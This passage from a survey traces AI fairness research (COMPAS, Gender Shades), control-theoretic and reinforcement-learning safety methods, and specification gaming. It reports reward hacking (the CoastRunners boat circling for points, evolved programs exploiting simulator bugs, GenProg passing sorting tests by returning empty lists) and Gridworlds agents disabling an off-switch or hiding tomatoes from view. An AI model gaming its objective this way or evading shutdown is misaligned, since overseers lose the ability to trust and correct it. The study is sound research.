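Individual fairness requires that if the distance *d* between two loan applicants is 0.1, their chances of getting the loan differ by at most 0.1. Group fairness instead compares rates between groups. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that a system can satisfy statistical parity and still treat people badly, for instance if a firm deliberately interviews the least qualified members of a minority to justify rejecting them later. Their own definition is weak because somebody has to decide how to measure *d*, and that decision can contain the prejudice that the definition should exclude.

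Individual fairness also had a forerunner. Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that hiring is unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired for it. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat this as a special case of the 2012 definition, with similarity between people measured by their chance of success. Guion recognised that nobody can observe that chance directly.

### The COMPAS dispute

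COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime, based largely on a questionnaire. In 2016 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as higher risk. The main comparison covers 7,214 defendants, and the results for the two largest groups were as follows (the last row is calculated from ProPublica's published counts).

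| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Arrested again, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have received a low-risk label. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the conclusion of bias. It argued for predictive parity, the comparison in the third row, where the two groups differ by only four percentage points. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, who are criminal-justice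 researchers, also criticized the investigation and showed that COMPAS was calibrated, so a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Some critics thought the cut-off of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at 7 as well.

Chouldechova showed why both sides' figures could be correct. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. In a group of *n* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pn* reoffenders. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do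 not reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

A risk tool can have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups but different false positive rates if the groups reoffend at different base rates. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so the tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 70% of its flags are right, it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 13%. If the tool instead had false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups, a high-risk label would be right 70% of the time in the first group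 but only 50% of the time in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of these exceptions nearly does. COMPAS was right about 61% of the time and the base rates were 51% and 39%, so neither exception applied. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

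*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes the disagreement to be mainly about which standard of fairness to apply, and the mathematics supports that reading.<br>

Unequal error rates, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* calls "disparate mistreatment", matter most to defendants who will not reoffend, while calibration is more useful to a judge reading a score. Chouldechova worked out the effect of unequal error rates when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label added 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants would mean that black defendants who would not have reoffended served about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing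 in July 2016, before the debate was settled, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly measure policing, and a score can be calibrated to arrests without being calibrated to crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this their central objection to the claim that fairness reduces accuracy, since a model can predict arrests less accurately without predicting crime less accurately. They also report that regression models worsen the racial bias in the data. They call ProPublica's dataset the training data of COMPAS, but ProPublica compiled it from records of people whom COMPAS had already scored. The finding therefore applies more to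 similar models trained on that dataset than to COMPAS.

### Gender Shades and computer vision

Fairness research reached computer vision with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Two existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3% of all faces, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, and the figures for Face++ were 34.5% and 0.8%.

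The impossibility result mattered little here, because near-perfect prediction was evidently possible for some faces. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the programs and reported in 2019 that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The problem is more like the failures of image classifiers on unfamiliar collections than like the COMPAS dispute. For both the face programs and the image classifiers, a good average on a narrow test set hid poor performance on people or pictures that the set barely covered.

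### Divisions by application in 2026

By then a workshop on fairness had grown into a conference, now called FAccT, where researchers from different applications could meet. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 or later, and sorted them by hand into five domains. General methods made up 46.1%, language models and language processing 21.8%, health 16.6%, recommender systems 10.0% and methods for networks of linked data 5.5%. The 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues was the third most cited.

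Shrestha and colleagues then used a program to group the abstracts by similarity of meaning, which produced four clusters. One cluster contained 87.0% of the health papers, and one contained 85.5% of the papers on recommender systems. Papers on general methods appeared in all four, though 80.6% were in one. Agreement between the clusters and the hand-sorted domains was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

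That figure probably overstates the division somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings that best separated the study's five domains. With the software's default settings, agreement fell to 0.36 and only three clusters formed, but most health papers still fell into one cluster, and so did most papers on recommender systems. Similarity between abstracts also doesn't show whether researchers read or cite work from other domains. The study can't show whether the communities that started fairness research have merged or still work separately, because it doesn't include lending, criminal justice or computer vision among its domains.

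## How did control engineers and roboticists approach the safety of learning systems?

Control engineers modeled how a machine moves, defined the states in which it does no harm, and designed a controller that provably keeps it in those states. Reinforcement learning researchers often had no model of the machine, so they let a program learn by trial and error and looked for ways to make accidents rarer. Safety engineers, who are responsible for whole cars and aircraft, asked for documented evidence that the designers had found and dealt with every foreseeable hazard.

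### What a safety proof needs

A proof starts from a model of the system's dynamics, an equation for how its state changes over time:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, a, b)$$

Here *x* is the state, *ẋ* is its rate of change, *a* is the controller's action and *b* is a disturbance such as wind. For a robot driving towards a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed, the action is how hard it accelerates or brakes, and a slippery floor is a disturbance. The engineer also specifies the safe states, in this case those where the robot has not hit the wall. The proof must show that a robot that starts in a safe state always remains in safe states, for every disturbance within stated limits.

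In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace this idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out the condition for a system to stay within a set of states, which is that its motion at the edge of the set must not point outwards. Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, as engineers apparently did in the 2000s. But Ames and colleagues argue that control theory paid much less attention to safety than to stability, the tendency of a system to settle at a desired state. A cruise control that always returns to the chosen speed is stable, but it can still let the car hit the one in front.

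### Reachability analysis

A robot one metre from a wall is in a safe state but may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Reachability analysis finds all the states from which an accident is unavoidable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method using the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart.

The engineer first defines a function *g(x)* that is negative in the unsafe states, such as the distance between the aircraft minus five miles, and then treats the situation as a game. One player steers the first aircraft and tries to make *g* as large as possible at the end of some period. The other steers the second aircraft, tries to make *g* as small as possible, and can react instantly to whatever the first player does. A plan that works against such an opponent also works against any wind within the assumed limits,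 even though wind does not react to a pilot.

A computer then works backwards from the end of the period, which has time 0. For each state and each earlier time *t*, it calculates the value *G(t, x)* that *g* will have at the end if both players make the best possible choices:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\,\min_{b}\; \nabla G \cdot f(x,a,b) = 0, \qquad G(0,x) = g(x)$$

The product ∇*G* · *f* is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves, and the first player picks the action that maximizes this rate under the worst disturbance. The states with a negative value form the backward reachable set, from which the second player can force the aircraft too close together. From any state outside the set and its edge, the first player can prevent this, and the calculation also gives the action that does so. This basic version covers only the end of the period, so safety analyses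 normally use a variant that covers every moment up to it.

In the wall example, a robot that travels at 4 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres to stop. If a slippery floor can cut its braking to 2 m/s², it needs 4 metres. At that speed, a robot three metres from the wall is safe on a dry floor, but it is in the backward reachable set if the engineer counts a slippery floor among the possible disturbances.

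Engineers have used the method for automatic aircraft landing and aerial refuelling, among other tasks. Its main weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because computers traditionally solve the equation on a grid covering all states. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points and one for six has a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large problems into small ones, and researchers later extended the analysis to a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with ten variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor aboard the robot.

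### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces this backward calculation with a test on the current state. The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive in the safe states and zero at their edge. Nagumo's condition restricts the motion only at the edge itself, so some earlier methods went further and required that *h* never decrease anywhere. That is stricter than necessary, since a robot that obeys it can never move towards the wall at all. Ames and colleagues use a looser condition, which in its simplest form is

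$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

If *h* is the robot's distance to the wall, *h* decreases at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ γ*h*. With γ = 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 5 m/s at 10 metres, 1 m/s at 2 metres and zero at the wall. A robot that starts 10 metres away and always drives at the limit is 3.7 metres away after two seconds. It keeps slowing down as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

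The condition also corrects small errors. If the boundary is a painted line instead of a wall and the robot slides 0.2 metres past it, *h* is −0.2 and the condition requires the robot to move back at 0.1 m/s or more.

This gives engineers a way to use a controller that they don't trust, such as a neural network. They add a filter that replaces each command *u*_learned with the closest command that meets the condition:

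$$u = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

At 2 metres from the wall, the filter lowers a network command of 3 m/s to 1 m/s but leaves a command of 0.6 m/s unchanged. The proof covers the filter and the model of the robot, so nobody has to understand the network. Ames and colleagues also report that if some controller can keep the system within a bounded set of safe states with a smooth edge, then *h* meets a condition of this kind, with a suitable increasing function of *h* in place of γ*h*.

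The speed limit in the example assumes that the robot can change its speed at will. Following it from 10 metres requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than the robot can manage on the slippery floor. At 40 metres the rule would allow 20 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. The engineer must therefore build the limits of the brakes into *h*, which is much harder than measuring a distance. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reviews high-order versions for cases where the controls affect *h* only indirectly (as braking affects distance through speed), and adaptive versions for systems whose properties are uncertain. Other researchers combine the two methods, using reachability analysis to avoid designing *h* by hand. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*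 (2026) builds on work that connects reachability with barrier functions and with reinforcement learning.

### Limits on average harm

The standard framework for safety in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process is a formal model of reinforcement learning in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost *c* for harm and a limit *d* on the expected total:

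$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy and *r_k* and *c_k* are the reward and cost at step *k*. Many fairness constraints have a similar form, since they also limit an average.

In the infusion pump example, the bold policy left the safe range in one hour out of 500 and still outscored the cautious one, because the penalty was only 10. If the hospital instead sets a limit of one such hour in 1,000, the bold policy exceeds it. A common way to solve such problems, the Lagrangian method, keeps raising the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit. Here, the cautious policy overtakes the bold one once the penalty passes 30. The designers only have to say how much harm is acceptable, which is easier to discuss with a doctor than the size of a penalty.

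A limit on expected harm still guarantees much less than a control engineer's proof. Suppose the limit allowed one hour in 500 outside the safe range, and the pump treated 100 patients for 100 hours each. A policy could then meet the limit with 20 hours outside the range, even if all 20 fell on one patient.

Javier García and Fernando Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning in 2015 and divided its methods into two families. The first adds a safety factor to what the program optimises. For example, a program can minimise the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes instead of over all outcomes. The second uses outside knowledge to change how the program explores. A reinforcement learning program has to try actions whose effects it can't yet predict, so it can do damage during training even if the finished policy is safe. One proposal allowed only policies under which the program could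 get from any state to any other, so that it could not get stuck. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable, so the researchers used an approximation and tested it on two simulated tasks.

### Control and reinforcement learning on one scale

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that publications on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens to more than a thousand within a few years of that survey. Recent surveys had covered either control or reinforcement learning, and Brunke and colleagues wanted to give researchers in both fields a common vocabulary. They described the work of both fields as one optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the policy that minimises a cost function, given the system's dynamics and a set of safety constraints. The dynamics, cost function and constraints may each be partly unknown.

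Brunke and colleagues graded safety on three levels. At level III, the system is certain to meet its constraints at every moment. At level II, it meets them with at least a chosen probability. At level I, the design only encourages safe behaviour, for instance through a penalty or a limit on expected harm. Constrained Markov decision processes normally belong at level I because they limit expected harm. The table compares three kinds of method.

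| Method | What it needs in advance | Usual safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Control methods that learn the uncertain part of a model | A model of the robot and assumptions about the model's errors | II or III |
| Reinforcement learning that encourages safety | Usually no model of the robot | I |
| A safety filter around a learned controller | A model of the robot and assumptions about the model's errors | II or III |

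Control methods guarantee safety by allowing for the worst case at every step, which usually makes the controller perform poorly. Learning helps because better knowledge of the robot makes the worst case less severe. Reinforcement learning can handle robots that nobody has modelled, but it gives up the guarantee. A safety filter can restore the guarantee only where a model exists, and the learned controller may keep issuing commands that would cross the safety limit, which makes the robot's behaviour inefficient.

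Brunke and colleagues tried one example of each in simulation. They gave a controller a model that overstated a quadrotor's mass by 50%, and the drone quickly broke its position limit. After the controller had learned corrections from 800 data points, or 80 seconds of flight, the drone stayed within the limit. The reinforcement learning programs had to balance a pole on a moving cart and used more than nine hours of simulated time. One of them had a safety layer, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one, and it broke the limits less often than a program that was only penalized for getting near them. In the last test, a filter kept a poorly trained program within limits that it otherwise broke. The tasks differed, so the 80 seconds and nine hours are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how much data a rough model can replace.

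Some ideas had already crossed between the communities. The safety layer from reinforcement learning solves almost the same problem as the control engineers' filter. Robust control inspired robust Markov decision processes, which optimise for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. Reinforcement learning researchers also trained one program to disturb another, much as image researchers train classifiers on adversarial examples. For linear systems, one early method of this type learned the same policy that can be derived mathematically from robust control theory. Later versions of these methods often dropped the assumptions that had made proofs possible.

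Even a level III guarantee depends on assumptions that engineers find hard to check before the robot runs, such as a known bound on the disturbances. Most of the methods also assume that the robot can measure its own state directly, which is doubtful for a robot that relies on cameras. Many of the methods had worked only on toy problems.

### Hazards, standards and safety cases

Safety engineers expect parts to fail, so they ask how much harm the whole system might do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is considered safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The results in aviation have been impressive. At the 2022 rate of fatal accidents on commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being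 in one.

*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) works through the usual steps of safety engineering for a self-driving truck. The engineers first define the conditions in which the truck may drive, called the operational domain, which in this example is a freeway. They divide it into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left. In the hazard analysis, they list what could go wrong in each scenario: a collision at the front, rear or side, or the truck leaving the road. In the risk assessment, they estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is and set a target, here at most one death in 100 million hours. They then choose countermeasures, such as a minimum following distance, and derive requirements for the brakes, the steering, the controller's response time and the accuracy of its perception. Finally, they build the truck, test it against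 the requirements and monitor it in use.

Testing alone could not confirm such a target. A hundred million hours is about 11,400 years of non-stop driving, so even a fleet of 1,000 trucks would need more than 11 years to cover it once. Engineers therefore also rely on a design process set out in functional safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers aviation software. Engineers also assign systems a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and higher levels require more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter design limits. Traffic lights might need level 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4.

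These standards mainly deal with faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a car's camera works as designed but fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. In many industries, developers collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every claim in the argument. Evidence for the claim that a truck stops in time might include brake tests, measured response times and the error rate of the cameras.

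### Why learned components fit badly

The standard process assumes that somebody writes down what each component must do and then checks that the component does it. The National Academies explain that training examples serve as the specification for a learned component, but no set of examples covers every possible input. An engineer can state that a truck must detect pedestrians, but nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in pixels. Mathematical verification doesn't solve this problem, because the best methods available to the committee worked only on networks and image collections far smaller than those in use.

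Error rates are another obstacle. The committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, while safety standards can require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because one misread image need not cause an accident and a car has several sensors. If their errors were independent, seven sensors that were each wrong 5% of the time would all be wrong at once less than one time in a billion. But fog or an unfamiliar vehicle can mislead several sensors at once, so adding sensors helps much less than this calculation suggests.

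Safety engineers also rely on keeping a system within its operational domain. A truck approved for dry daytime freeways should notice fog and stop driving itself, but if it uses a learned vision component to detect fog, that component makes errors too. Empirical risk minimisation also sacrifices accuracy in rare situations, as it did for the smaller group of patients, and on the road these may be the deadliest. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning, and many don't address it directly.

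### The National Academies' diagnosis

In *Machine Learning Safety* (2018), José Faria tried to introduce the two sides to each other by explaining learning algorithms to engineers at a symposium on safety-critical systems, and safety to machine learning practitioners. A 2020 account also described two safety communities. In 2025 the National Academies still found "minimal interaction" between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, and named their different methods, standards and cultures as the fundamental challenge. The committee criticised machine learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and described the safety community as sceptical of AI models. This is expert judgement, not a count of joint papers or citations, but the standards that leave out machine learning are concrete evidence for it.

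The committee called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. Its central proposal is to develop learned components scenario by scenario instead of assuming one fixed distribution. Engineers would list the scenarios in the operational domain, set an accuracy target for each based on the potential harm, and collect training data until the component meets every target. A separate team would collect its own test data.

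A National Academies committee listed ten research gaps. Several concern data, such as the need for tools to specify what a component's training set must contain and for public datasets that record how severe the harm in each scenario could be. Others concern learning. Researchers need algorithms that keep risk low when the mix of scenarios changes, and ways to detect when a model relies on a shortcut, like one that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Components should also report their uncertainty accurately, so that when a car predicts a pedestrian's path with 99% confidence, the prediction is right 99% of the time. The remaining gaps concern verification and testing. The committee wants researchers to evaluate whole systems in use instead of isolated models.

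Some of the tools exist in early form. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that alters the behaviour of nearby vehicles in a simulator to find situations in which a self-driving system crashes. It raised the number of collisions by 376%, and retraining on the new cases brought collisions down to 17.7% of cases. That rate is still far too high, although these situations were chosen to cause crashes. Another method estimates how often a system that detects runways will fail. Random simulation produced a failure in 0.6% of samples, so the researchers searched for failures and found them in 57.2%. To correct for oversampling failures, they weighted each sample by a ratio of probabilities, as Shimodaira did for covariate shift, and estimated the failure probability at about 0.6%.

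No such method can list every situation in advance. Engineers test whether a component notices unfamiliar objects by showing it objects they have held back, but they cannot check before release whether these resemble the surprises it will meet. Dietterich therefore adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is itself a control problem. The controller includes the company that runs the system, its regulators and elected officials, and the disturbances include budget cuts as well as new kinds of vehicle. These people can act on near misses and anomalies before anyone gets hurt, and in Dietterich's account only people do this work today.

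## How did reinforcement learning and recommendation research meet the specification problem?

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the specification problem when their programs earned high rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted. Designers of recommender systems encountered it when they maximised clicks and found that clicks were a poor measure of what users valued. An economist and a social scientist had each described the underlying problem in the 1970s.

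### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. British economists had found a stable relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and officials hoped to use it to set policy, but it broke down in the early 1970s. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

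Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social programmes in 1976. He argued that the more a decision depends on a number, the more people will distort both the number and the activity it is supposed to track. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' test scores, and the contractor taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

Both men were writing about people who respond to incentives, but a learning algorithm can produce the same result without a motive. It tries many behaviours and keeps those that score highest. If the score matches the goal for most behaviours but not for a few, the algorithm will tend to end up with one of those few.

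### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program rewarded only on arrival may practise for a very long time before it first reaches the goal by accident, so they used shaping, a method from behavioural psychology in which the trainer also rewards steps in the right direction. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

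*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of the problem. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. A program that repeats this forever earns more than one that goes to the goal and stops.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

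$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. The program multiplies a reward by γ for every step it has to wait for that reward. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential, so a program that returns to its starting point gains no bonus overall, whatever route it takes. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back now loses an extra 3 points. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

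With a discount factor below 1, the bonuses along a path of *N* steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle of the path appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain. As the path gets longer, γ^*N* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(*s*₀). That amount depends only on where the program started, so the bonus can't make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some task.

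They tested the method on a grid where the program lost 1 point per step and each attempted move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to the negative of the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Programs with this bonus learned faster. The ideal potential for each state would be the most reward obtainable from it, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

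The theorem guarantees only that the bonus won't change which policies are best under the original reward. If that reward is wrong, the policies that are best under it are still wrong.

### Evolved programs that exploited their simulators

Researchers in digital evolution had the same problem with a different kind of algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of programs or designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and copies the best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked people in the field for stories of surprising results and published 32 of the 90 submitted. Most of these stories had circulated only by word of mouth, because the researchers had treated the results as bugs to fix.

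In 1997, a researcher named Feldt used evolutionary search to develop software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced almost perfect scores nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

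In the other case, Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some of the new creatures, each a few large blocks on top of a long pole, appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. Each kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, which counted as a great jump.

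Lehman and colleagues collected stories for their surprise value, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. But they say the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected, which they recognise as an instance of Goodhart's and Campbell's laws.

### The boat race and AI Safety Gridworlds

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat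 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This explanation is correct but incomplete. A potential-based bonus would have cancelled out around the circle, but the designers would also have had to add a reward for finishing the race, because such a bonus needs a sound underlying reward.

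*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this and other failures into small tests on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent sees a reward function, *R*, but not a second function, *R\**, which measures what the researchers want. Leike and colleagues call a test a robustness problem if the two functions are the same and a specification problem if they differ. The table describes their specification tests.

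| Test | What the agent gets a reward for | What the researchers want |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Reaching a goal, sometimes prevented by an interruption | That it does not disable the interruption |
| Side effects | Reaching a goal | That it does not push a box where it can't be moved back |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal, with a penalty for a shortcut only when watched | That it never takes the shortcut |
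| Boat race | Entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction | Laps of the track |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered |

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. In every test in the table except the off-switch, both earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden function. The agents stepped back and forth on one arrow tile instead of sailing round the track, and they put a bucket over their heads so that every tomato looked watered. In the off-switch test, A2C learned to disable the interruption and Rainbow did not. The researchers expected the failures because the agents had no information about the hidden function. The specification tests therefore illustrate the problem well but add little evidence about how common it is.

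The robustness tests were fairer to the agents. One test trained two agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, minus 1 for each step, but the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed version. In another test, the agents had to learn to cross an island without stepping into the water. Both learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning it. Leike and colleagues thus grouped distribution shift, adversaries and safe exploration under robustness, although statisticians, security researchers and control engineers had studied them separately. None of their tests covered fairness. The next year, DeepMind researchers added assurance as a third heading.

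Leike and colleagues suggested that specification problems deserve higher priority. An agent earns more reward as it becomes more robust, so training encourages robustness, but nothing in a faulty reward encourages the agent to correct it. Their lava test shows a limit to the claim about robustness. Training can encourage an agent to cope only with changes it meets during training, and these agents had never seen the bridge move.

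### Specification in formal verification

In formal methods, a program either meets its specification or doesn't. A case collected by Lehman and colleagues helps compare this with a reward. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs, and its fitness function counts the tests a program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

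A full specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Verification would prove that a program meets both conditions for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But if the engineer had written down only the first condition, a verifier would have accepted a program that always returns an empty list. A proof shows that a program meets its written specification, but not that the specification matches what the engineer wanted.

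The two kinds of specification, requirements and rewards, also fail in different ways. The requirement that the infusion pump always stay within its safe range is met even if the pump never leaves the lowest rate, 2 millilitres an hour, while the patient's blood pressure collapses. A program given a reward is built to maximize it, so any error in the reward can have larger effects as the program gets better at finding high scores.

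Formal requirements work best where engineers can describe the inputs exactly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could specify that a network must give a certain kind of advice whenever another aircraft is far away and slow.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

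If people find it hard to write down what they want, a program might work it out by watching them. Stuart Russell proposed this in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. The inverse problem starts with the policy π* of an expert and looks for a reward *R* under which no other policy would do better from any state:

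$$V_R^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_R^{\pi}(s) \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s$$

Here *V* is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Too many rewards satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then equally good. So does any reward that differs from a correct one by a potential-based bonus, since Ng and colleagues had shown that such bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that are simple and that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

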